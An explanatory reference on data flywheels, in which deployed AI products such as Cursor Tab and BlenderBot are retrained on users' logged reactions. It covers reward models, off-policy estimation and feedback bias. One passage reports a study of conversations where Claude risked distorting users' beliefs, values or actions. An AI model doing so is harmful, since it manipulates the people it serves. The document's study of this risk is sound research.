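# Data flywheels in deployed AI products: training models on their own users' interactions, and the risks of the loop

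## What a data flywheel is

A data flywheel is a loop in which people use an AI product, the developer trains the model on records of that use, and the changed model goes back to the same people. Search engines and recommender systems worked this way long before chatbots and coding assistants. The name comes from the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning. It suggests that each turn of the loop makes the next one easier, but that claim needs its own evidence.

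Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, runs such a loop. While a programmer types, a model called Tab predicts the next edit, and the editor shows the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or continues without it, and Cursor logs the choice. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on this data. Training makes suggestions like those programmers accepted more likely and suggestions like those they rejected less likely. Releasing the new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

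The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the loop mostly removed suggestions they would have rejected.

### The stages of one turn

One turn of the flywheel has seven stages: deploy, log, interpret, select, retrain, test and redeploy. Deployment makes a checkpoint available to users. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The interaction log then records what each user asked, what the model produced and what the user did next.

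Even logging users' interactions involves choices about how to interpret them. The open-source project RLinf rebuilt Cursor's loop with a public coding plugin. Its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* says that pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, while ten seconds without Tab, or any other edit, counts as refusing it. The log therefore records a refusal both when a programmer thinks the suggestion is wrong and when they look away to answer the phone.

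Interpretation turns such records into a training signal, usually a score for good or bad. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Selection discards records that are private, unsafe, repetitive or uninformative, and retraining changes the model's weights. The developer then tests the updated model, because an update can make it worse in unexpected ways. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) run every updated version of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, through evaluation suites and deploy it only if they find no significant regression. Their whole cycle takes about five hours.

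Other loops retrain the model when its performance drops. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk-management tool for online commerce whose expert users correct its reasoning. A new round of training on those corrections starts automatically when a seven-day rolling measure of the tool's performance drops 5% from its level after the last update.

### How the retraining works

A language model can be seen as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the outputs are its possible continuations. The training methods below all change those probabilities, and they differ mainly in the information they need.

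In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs paired with responses worth imitating, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. An expert's corrected answer suits this method well, but a bare rejection does not because it contains no response to imitate.

A reward model makes use of judgements. It is a second model that predicts how people would judge or react to an output, and developers commonly train it on pairs of responses of which a person preferred one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, use a standard form of the training loss:

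$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ the response the person chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, $r$ the score from the reward model, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Under this model, a person is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same score, and has about an 88% chance of preferring a response that scores 2 points higher than the other.

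Reinforcement learning then optimises the policy itself. The model produces outputs, each output earns a reward signal (from a reward model, from a check, or straight from a user's reaction), and training raises the probability of outputs that scored well. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of their reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

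$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so showing it pays only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things, but the sum shows how much a developer decides by picking two numbers. They fix how sure the model must be before it interrupts someone.

The update follows from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot R(s,a)\big]$$

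$J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ the weights, $s$ the situation (here, the state of the programmer's code), $a$ the output, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability the policy gave to that output. The first factor is the direction to move the weights to make $a$ more probable. Multiplying it by the reward $R$ and averaging over many logged events gives an update that makes outputs users accepted more probable and outputs they rejected less probable.

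Pushed hard enough, a model can raise its reward while losing abilities it had before. The classic safeguard is a penalty for moving far from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the combined objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

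The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability. It is the average, over outputs from the new model, of the log of the new probability minus the log of the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives a formula for the optimum, where the new policy equals the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. If the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, the odds in favour of the better one grow by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, they grow by a factor of about 22,000, so the reference model hardly matters.

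By 2026 many recipes for reasoning models and agents had dropped this penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Part of Lambert's explanation is that rewards from automatic verification are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are. A user's approval is not automatic verification, so this reason for dropping the penalty seems to apply poorly to data flywheels.

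The policy gradient formula also holds only for on-policy data, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that training is updating. After a single update, a deployed product's logged outputs come from an earlier version and are therefore off-policy. Cursor addresses this by quickly releasing a new checkpoint and gathering fresh reactions to it. The usual alternative is to reweight old data by multiplying each logged output's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO, a widely used method, limits how much that ratio can affect the update. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues prefer to stay on-policy or nearly so because they think off-policy training raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

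Evaluation suites cannot show how users will react to a new checkpoint, so developers run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare outcomes. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the model rather than from differences between the two groups of users. Meta's A/B tests for its social chatbots each ran for seven days, which is too short to reveal much about effects that take months to appear. A/B tests also reveal nothing about outcomes that developers don't measure.

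### Three loops with one name

Companies and researchers use the term "data flywheel" loosely, for at least three different things. NVIDIA's *Data Flywheel*, a vendor's explanation, lists six steps that cover retraining as well as guardrails (filters on what a system may take in or produce) and retrieval (looking up documents when a user asks a question).

In the loops that concern this reference, data from users changes a model's weights. Cursor's and Meta's are of this kind.

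Other loops change the model's prompts, the documents it can retrieve, its tools or its written rules, but not its weights. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes such a loop in a system that audits shipping documents. Human auditors still review every case, and software groups the system's errors. Once five or more similar errors accumulate, a revision round changes one or two rules and tests them on past cases. The rules amounted to 1,193 lines of Python, and the system made no calls to a language model over 22 days of deployment.

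A loop can also run without users, with a model training on its own machine-checked attempts. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a loop for ByteDance's model for operating computers. The latest version attempts tasks, an automatic check sorts the attempts, and the good ones become fine-tuning examples for the next version.

The distinction matters for safety because a change in weights is harder to inspect than a changed rule, which an auditor can read, object to and reverse. The weight change is spread over billions of numbers, so the developer learns what it did mainly by testing the new model.

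### From search clicks to coding assistants

The early work came from web search. Training a search engine used to require experts to judge how relevant pages were to queries. This was slow and expensive, and users seldom gave explicit feedback when asked. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) proposed training on the engine's existing logs, which recorded the query, the ranking the user saw, and the links the user clicked.

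Joachims also showed why simply counting clicks doesn't work. An earlier experiment had compared three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality. Over roughly 1,400 queries per method, the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (between 6.0 and 6.3), because users pick the most promising links among those they see, however good or bad the whole list is. But a click does indicate how a link compares with others the user saw. If someone reading from the top clicks the links at positions 1, 3 and 7, they must have passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, so link 3 probably suited them better. By the same reasoning, link 7 probably suited them better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims trained a ranking function on such pairs, and after a couple of hundred training examples it gave one group of users better results than Google did.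 Reward models for chatbots learn from pairs in much the same way. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Query Chains*, later extended the idea to people who rephrase a query several times in search of the same thing.

Recommender systems, which pick the products, films or posts a person sees, draw on similar evidence: clicks, views and purchases. With language models, users at first supplied the prompts but not the judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on prompts that customers had typed into an earlier version, after a notice that OpenAI might use them for training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. Users rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the first ones. Once a model that followed instructions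 was available, its users supplied the instructions for training the next, much as in a flywheel.

Research groups released chatbots partly to gather conversations, and coding assistants collected users' reactions as well as their requests. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar took apart GitHub's Copilot and found a small filter that scored each moment on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, though nobody outside GitHub knew what data the filter was trained on. Cursor builds the decision about whether to show a suggestion into the model itself. Its engineers described this approach in September 2025 and called it unusual, because most providers still trained on fixed datasets or the work of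 paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

### The model influences its own training data

In all these systems, the deployed model helps determine which data its successor will learn from. This difficulty mostly does not arise in ordinary machine learning, where a model that sorts X-rays, for example, does not change the X-rays.

Search is the clearest example. Joachims pointed out that a page at position 10,000 gets practically no clicks even if it is the best match for the query, because no user scrolls that far. If a developer took the missing clicks as proof of irrelevance, the page would stay where it was and again get practically no clicks. Copilot's filter raises the same problem. When the filter holds back a suggestion, there is no record of whether the programmer would have wanted it, so if the filter is wrong about some class of suggestions, the log of reactions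 contains no data for correcting the error.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called this a direct feedback loop and listed it among the maintenance costs of machine learning at Google. They wrote that the correct solution in theory is to use bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options to learn about them. But these algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of options in a real product. Simpler remedies are to add some randomness to what the system shows, or to keep the model from influencing part of the data. Deliberately varying outputs to learn how people respond to the alternatives is known as exploration, and it means that some users get an output the system rated second best. Sculley and colleagues thought that a second kind of loop, in which two systems affect each other through the world, was harder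 to handle. For example, if one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, improving either one changes the clicks that both learn from.

Users and their surroundings change too. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) treats a deployed model and the system it models as evolving together. Its example is a Mexican social-services programme whose interventions change the household profiles that its targeting model later receives. A coding assistant changes its own input on a small scale many times a day, because each suggestion the programmer accepts becomes part of the code the model uses to predict the next one.

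Such a loop does not have to reinforce its own mistakes, according to *Agentic Routing* (2026). The paper argues that a router, a component that decides which of several models should handle each step of a task, can safely be trained on logs from earlier routers if the logs also record what happened afterwards. If a router gives a hard step to a weak model and the step fails, the log records the failure, and training can treat that choice as a negative example instead of copying it. This argument is sound if the log contains enough alternative choices in comparable situations, which a router that always chooses the same way will not provide, and if the labels for success and failure are reliable. In the paper's design, the labels come from the environment, for example from whether a task failed and how much it cost to recover. In most consumer products, they come from users, who may accept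 wrong answers.

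## Why prototypes produce useful data

A log of users' reactions holds no evidence about outputs that users never saw, such as the suggestions that Copilot's filter held back. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, called such logs biased, because the outputs the old system favoured appear too often, and incomplete, because feedback on the rest is missing. If the logging system never varied its choices, training can settle on an inferior policy no matter how much data the log contains.

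Polished products often show users only the most probable output. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, noted that commercial translation systems usually do this to avoid risk. A prototype is an early, internal or limited version released partly to learn from its use. It can vary its outputs more freely because fewer people depend on it and many of them know it is an experiment.

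The variation makes the data useful, though, and a mature service can create it too. Netflix sets aside a small share of its traffic and picks the artwork and video previews for those viewers at random, with known probabilities (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026, *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*).

Logs without variation can still be useful. Lawrence and colleagues simulated a translation system that logged only its single best translation of each sentence, using a comparison with a human translation in place of a user's rating. Training on those logs improved the system by up to 2 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. They conjecture that the variety of source sentences provided enough exploration, because the model could apply what it learned from one sentence to others. That seems plausible for word choice, but if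 a chatbot never asks clarifying questions, its logs will contain no user reactions to them, however varied the prompts.

### How prototypes vary what users see

The easiest method is random sampling, in which the product draws each next token (a word or piece of a word) according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that Cursor's live training depends on this randomness. Sampling also gives the propensity, the probability with which the system chose the output it showed. But samples from one model tend to be similar, and a developer learns almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

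Showing two replies side by side yields more information from each user. The same person judges both answers to the same prompt, so differences between people or tasks cannot explain the preference. However, the user has to read both replies.

Putting several models behind one interface gives larger contrasts. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) ran a role-playing game that randomly picked a chatbot from a pool for each dialogue, so they could compare the chatbots by how often players went on to another dialogue.

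People in opt-in test groups are willing to use an unfinished system, but the developer still has to randomly assign them to versions. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) put a small and a large version of a chatbot on a public website at different times. Users liked 3.41% of the small model's messages and 4.0% of the large model's. They warn that the figures may not be comparable, because the visitors may have changed along with the model.

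### Estimating how a different policy would do

When a system has varied its outputs and logged its propensities, a developer can estimate how another policy would have performed without deploying it. The standard tool is the inverse-propensity estimate:

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged events. In event $i$, $x_i$ is the situation, $y_i$ the output the user saw, and $r_i$ the reward, say 1 if the user accepted the output and 0 if not. The new policy would have chosen that output with probability $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$, and $p_i$ is its logged propensity. Dividing by $p_i$ cancels the old system's habits, because an output it chose rarely counts for more each time it appears. Multiplying by $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ then puts the new policy's habits in their place. In expectation the old probabilities drop out:

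$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is the reward the new policy would earn in situation $x$. The cancellation works only if $p$ is above zero for every output the new policy might choose.

A hypothetical assistant answers in style A with probability 95% and in style B with probability 5%. Over 1,000 requests, it shows A 950 times, and users accept 570 of those answers (60%). It shows B 50 times, and users accept 40 (80%).

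If a developer fine-tunes the model only on accepted outputs, 40 of the 610 training examples are in style B. If the new model reproduces those proportions, B's share rises from 5% to about 6.6%. The log contains good evidence that B is better, but this training barely uses it, because the number of accepted examples in a style depends on both how good the style is and how often the system showed it. Each further round would multiply B's odds by 0.8/0.6, so B would need 11 rounds in total to exceed half of all outputs.

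Reweighting gives a separate estimate of the acceptance rate for each policy. For a policy that always uses B, each accepted B answer counts 1/0.05 = 20 times and each A answer counts zero times, so the estimate is 40 × 20 / 1,000 = 80%. For a policy that always uses A, the estimate is 570 × (1/0.95) / 1,000 = 60%.

The estimate for B is based on only 50 answers, so its standard error, the typical error due to chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or nearly 6 percentage points. If the system had shown each style 500 times, the standard error would have been about 2 points. These figures are for a common variant of the formula, called self-normalised, which divides by the sum of the ratios instead of by $n$. The plain formula is noisier because its result also varies with how often B happened to be shown. If chance had produced 65 B answers instead of 50, with the same 80% acceptance, the plain estimate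 would be an impossible 104%, while the self-normalised one would stay at 80%.

| Probability of showing A and B | Standard error for B, self-normalised | Standard error for B, plain formula |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 5.7 points | 12.4 points |
| 50% and 50% | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 100% and 0% | no estimate | no estimate |

A 20-point gap between the styles would be hard to tell from chance with 12 points of noise, but fairly convincing with 6.

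### Where the estimate breaks down

If the system never shows B, the plain formula returns zero for the policy that always uses B, but only because the log contains no such answers. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these gaps blind spots and proves that the estimate leaves out exactly the reward that the new policy would earn on outputs the old one never chose.

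An unseen output is treated as having a reward of 0, which is the worst possible score when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards from −1 to 0 in which training could select a policy with a true average of −0.7 over one with −0.1, even with unlimited data, because 60% of the worse policy's choices are outputs that never appear in the data.

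They compare three remedies: forbidding outputs the old system never chose, predicting the rewards of those outputs from similar ones, and limiting how much probability a new policy may put on them. The last worked particularly well in their experiments and took little computation. It limits the harm if the unseen outputs turn out to be bad, but the developer still does not learn whether they were any good. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranked lists are severely biased when the logging system does not randomise.

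Outputs with small but positive propensities cause a different problem, because a few of them with huge weights can dominate the average. Developers often cap the ratio, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. In the example, a cap of 10 would halve the plain formula's error for B, but it would also halve the estimate to 40% and make B look worse than A. Swaminathan and Joachims instead add a penalty for noisy estimates to the training objective, so that training favours policies whose performance can be estimated reliably from the log.

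Spreading the choices evenly is not always best either. An even split works well for two styles, but with many options, most of the exploration would go to outputs nobody would deploy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this by evaluating a policy that divides its choices among the ten most rewarding actions. When the logging system chose uniformly among all actions, small samples often produced estimates close to zero or one, far from the policy's true value.

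Importance weights, which divide a reply's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, can become extreme with language models. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the weight for the whole reply is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Randomising a small decision that shapes the reply is easier. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) takes this approach for a health coach built on a language model, comparing policies for which tool to use and which style to answer in.

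That project also shows why a product should log propensities from the start. The researchers had to reconstruct them afterwards by fitting a model to the coach's past choices. For the choice of tool, the reconstructed probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. Such errors distort the estimate. If the true propensity is 5% and the reconstructed one is 10%, the output gets half the weight it should. Netflix logs the exact probability when it makes each choice, which Kong and colleagues consider the most important factor in getting offline estimates to match later results.

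Even so, Netflix uses the estimates to decide what to test. Two partial versions of a new artwork model looked clearly better offline on some screen formats but produced no significant gain in A/B tests. The full version looked better offline on three of five formats, by 1.1% to 5.7%, and raised Netflix's main discovery measure by 0.127% in a test of at least four weeks. Netflix considered this small gain worth having and adopted the model.

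### Choosing what to ask

Random variation wastes many questions on pairs of outputs whose ranking is already clear or that hardly differ. Researchers working on language models have recently tried to choose more informative questions. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind added 100 small networks to a reward model, each predicting which reply a person would choose. The language model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the algorithm asked about the pair on which the 100 predictions disagreed most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, that pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and either choice would have given the reward model new information. The algorithm updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts.

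With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. In conventional training, the developer collects all the choices before training the model. Some of the gain came from continuous updating, since a version that did this but asked about random pairs also beat the conventional method, though by less. Asghari and colleagues extended the fitted curves beyond their data to project a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

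The choices in this experiment came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. Its output was somewhat random, but it followed one standard and covered every question. Real users disagree with one another and mostly do not answer, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to a product, even if the principle does.

Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which questions to ask. Two poor replies can be hard to rank, but ranking them helps little if the model will soon stop producing either. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore describes the task as finding the uncertainties that matter most for improving the policy. It also argues that training on a fixed set of preferences wastes expensive feedback, because the developer cannot adapt the questions to what the model has learned. *Bootstrapping Exploration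 with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets more from each reaction by using written comments, which may explain what to change in an attempt that a score could only mark as bad. The method combines comments on a group of attempts to guide the next ones.

### Research chatbots released to collect data

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) tested the whole loop in public before most companies did. They suspected that conversations with paid online workers, the usual source of training data, differed from conversations with people who chose to chat without being paid.

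The 2020 role-playing game gave each player a character in a medieval fantasy world and a chatbot to talk to. For safety, the chatbots picked their lines from a list the researchers had checked for offensive language. Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, 13,188 players produced 41,131 dialogues. The researchers used the players' own lines as training examples because they assumed that an engaged player writes well even when the chatbot's lines are poor.

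The first chatbots, trained only on lines from paid workers, picked a player's actual next line out of 20 candidates 81.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.6% after retraining on 50,982 lines from the game, and to 87.6% after a further 180,010. The researchers paid only for advertisements to collect the game data, and each line cost about a fifth as much as one from a paid worker. Players were also slightly more likely to continue after talking to a chatbot trained on game data (by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7).

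Random assignment also showed that players were about 3 percentage points less likely to continue with the larger chatbots than with the smaller ones, which was not apparent from the accuracy scores. In a follow-up, paid workers found that a larger chatbot made fewer mistakes than a smaller one but was repetitive or boring more than twice as often.

BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, collected data from open conversation instead of a game. The 175-billion-parameter chatbot could search the web and ran on a public site for adults in the United States who agreed to let their conversations be used for research. Users could rate each message thumbs up or down, give a reason for a thumbs down, and untick a box to keep a conversation out of the data. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of these conversations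 and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users had rated only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages.

The raw log was of little use for training. In trials with a smaller model, a reward model judged 83.3% of replies good before any training on the log. Adding all the chatbot's logged messages to the training data raised this to 84.2%, while adding all the users' messages lowered it to 79.0%. The figure reached 90.4% when the researchers had the reward model label the chatbot's messages as good or bad, then trained the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. The same reward model supplied both the labels and the score, which inflates this result. But paid workers also rated 94.4% of the full-size successor's replies good after three rounds, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, on a sample of conversations without unsafe content.

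Users' own lines were excellent training data in the game but harmful in BlenderBot. The game awarded stars for staying in character, while BlenderBot's open website attracted many people who wanted to provoke the chatbot. Paid workers judged only 66% of the human messages on the website to be good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's. A prototype's design therefore affects both how much data it collects and which parts of that data are worth learning from.

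### Worse answers for some, and unrepresentative users

Continue rates in the game measure how much users lose when exploration gives them a weaker output. They ranged from about 68% for the least popular chatbot to 75% for the most popular, so roughly seven more players in a hundred stopped after a dialogue with the least popular one. That is a minor loss in a game, but a weak answer from a health coach could do its user much more harm, which is a good reason to limit exploration there to choices the developer already considers safe. Consent also helps. BlenderBot's site, for example, displayed a permanent banner warning that the model had problems.

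A harder problem is that a prototype's users may differ from later users. The best direct evidence comes from BlenderBot 3. Before its public release, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that this group's conversations were much less adversarial than those after the launch, triggered the safety filter less often, and touched far less on divisive politics or Meta itself. Press coverage and social media had changed who came and what they wanted to try. Xu and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, but anyone who had judged the chatbot's safety by the first group would have expected an easier launch.

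The chatbot's safety filter had a similar problem. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four standard test sets, all from sources included in its training, but only 51 on conversations from the deployment. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the filter had already been running on the site, so the unsafe messages left in the log were ones it had missed. Retraining on labelled messages from the deployment raised the score to 98.

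Reweighting by propensity corrects for which outputs the system chose, but not for a change in users. Suppose that in the earlier example enthusiasts accept style B 90% of the time and newcomers 50%, while both groups accept style A 60% of the time. If three quarters of the prototype's users are enthusiasts, the log correctly shows 80% acceptance for B. If only a tenth of the product's later users are enthusiasts, acceptance of B falls to 54%, and A becomes the better choice.

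A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can reweight the groups as well, if the prototype had enough newcomers to learn from. If it had none, their preferences are also missing from the data. The developer can avoid much of this problem by continuing to explore on a small share of traffic after launch, as Netflix does, because the reactions then come from current users.

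## Reading users' behaviour as feedback

Exploration gives a developer varied outputs, but few users say what they thought of them, so the developer has to work it out. Google's engineers have a chat assistant in their code editor, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every reply. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 of its regular users and found ratings on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. For the other turns, Google has only implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that someone has to interpret, such as what the engineer typed next.

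### What each signal can mean

A thumbs-up shows that the user approved, but the user may have approved of the wrong thing. Disapproval can also be mistaken. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts training data from public chat logs, found users complaining when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. An emoji is more ambiguous than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since a crying face under a sad story may be a compliment. Nie and colleagues tested models that predicted a range of user reactions, but used only two to select training data, which predicted whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

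Regenerating, or asking for another reply to the same prompt, usually counts as a rejection of the first reply. But users also regenerate when they want several options, such as five slogans to choose from. In 2023 ChatGPT displayed a question after regeneration about whether the second reply was better, worse or the same. When users answer, this removes much of the doubt.

Copying suggests that the user has a use for the reply. However, a programmer may copy code that fails in order to ask another chatbot why, and a user who only wanted a date will read it and copy nothing. Clicks on links provide a similar signal in research tools. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Users rated fewer than 2% of its reports, and clicks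 through to the papers predicted better than ratings whether users would return. Clicks are a suitable signal for a tool that finds papers, but a reader of a written summary may open a citation because the sentence citing it looks wrong.

Programmers keep or undo almost every edit a coding assistant makes, and each choice can serve as feedback. But a programmer may keep an edit without reading it, or undo a good one after deciding to drop the feature. Checking later whether the edit is still there catches some of the mistakes that were kept unread, but the feedback takes longer to arrive.

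Users often rephrase a question because the first answer missed the point, but they may also do so because the answer helped them see what to ask next. One user told a chatbot they were interested in how it worked and, after it explained, asked whether they could build one on their own computer. Labelling software classed the question as a complaint about missing information, while a human annotator classed it as a new request.

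Written corrections carry the most information because they can describe what was wrong. But the user may be mistaken, or the correction may apply only to them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a model trained on that correction might start giving everyone vegan recipes.

Tone is a weaker version of the same signal. Nam and colleagues had a language model grade the sentiment of each follow-up message. It marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, so sentiment provided a signal about 13 times as often as the rating buttons did. The model at first classified pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to separate the engineer's own words from the error log. The grades then matched human labels about 75% of the time.

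Retention, meaning whether users return the next day or month, is the signal closest to what a company wants commercially. But people also return to a poor tool because their employer provides it, or leave a good one because their project has ended. In Google's data, the correlation between an engineer's average tone in one four-week period and whether they returned in the next was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. Nam and colleagues also point out that retention data arrives late and doesn't show why users stayed or left.

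### Who responds

Even honest ratings mislead if the people who rate differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 replies and 70% of them satisfy the user. Users rate 0.5% of the replies that satisfy them and 2% of those that don't. The log contains 70,000 × 0.005 = 350 positive ratings and 30,000 × 0.02 = 600 negative ones. Apparent satisfaction is 350/950, or 37%, a little over half the true figure.

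In general, if $q$ is the true share of satisfying replies and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating,

$$\text{apparent satisfaction} = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

The two probabilities cancel only if they are equal. They resemble the propensities that correct for which outputs a system showed, but a developer can log those, whereas nobody logs the probability that a user will leave a rating. The same 350 positive and 600 negative ratings could come from a product that satisfies users 37% of the time, if all users rate 0.95% of the time, or from one that satisfies them 90% of the time, if satisfied users rate 0.39% of the time and dissatisfied users 6%. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not settle which is true.

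Apparent satisfaction can change over time because the bias has changed, even if true satisfaction has not. In the example, raising true satisfaction from 70% to 75% lifts the apparent figure from 37% to 43%. But if true satisfaction stays at 70% and a redesigned menu makes dissatisfied users a quarter less likely to rate, the apparent figure rises to 44%.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the models, from users trusting AI more, or from a change in who was submitting feedback.

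Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) try to correct the bias statistically in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all traffic instead of their share of ratings. This helps when, say, billing questions make up a much larger share of ratings than of traffic. However, dissatisfied users may still be more likely to rate within a topic, so the method also needs an assumption about the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

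They tested it on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which users would respond. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A rough assumption about response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, while versions with only weak assumptions were off by 22 to 33. They also cite a deployed product whose measured quality was 34% before correction and 83% after. The 83% comes from an earlier description of the same method, so it illustrates how large the correction can be but does not confirm that it is right.

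The proposal to estimate response rates from the imbalance between thumbs-down and thumbs-up ratings that the product already records seems risky. In the worked example, negative ratings outnumber positive ones by 1.7 to 1, while dissatisfied users are 4 times as likely to rate. Correcting by 1.7 would give a satisfaction rate of 50%, and correcting by the recorded imbalance would give 50% for any product. A developer would do better to ask a random sample of users directly, although some of them will ignore the question.

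Complaints can also come from satisfied people. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments in two product surveys with the same respondents' overall ratings. Positive comments were associated with high satisfaction, but negative comments were a poor indicator of low satisfaction. Many satisfied users had mentioned a single problem, probably hoping someone would fix it.

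### The survey of ChatGPT's feedback buttons

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the product's launch. 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated reply with the original, and 29% had written a comment, mostly about performance. Asked to choose their main reason for giving feedback from a list, respondents most often chose contributing to AI development and least often chose social or ethical concerns.

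The researchers argue that the design itself produces this pattern. It encourages quick, frequent, individual reactions to single replies and discourages users from discussing replies with one another or giving feedback as a group. Users also cannot revise a rating, so someone who accepts a medical answer and learns a week later that it was wrong cannot correct their feedback. People who don't use ChatGPT but are affected by it, such as teachers marking essays written with it, have no way to give feedback through the product.

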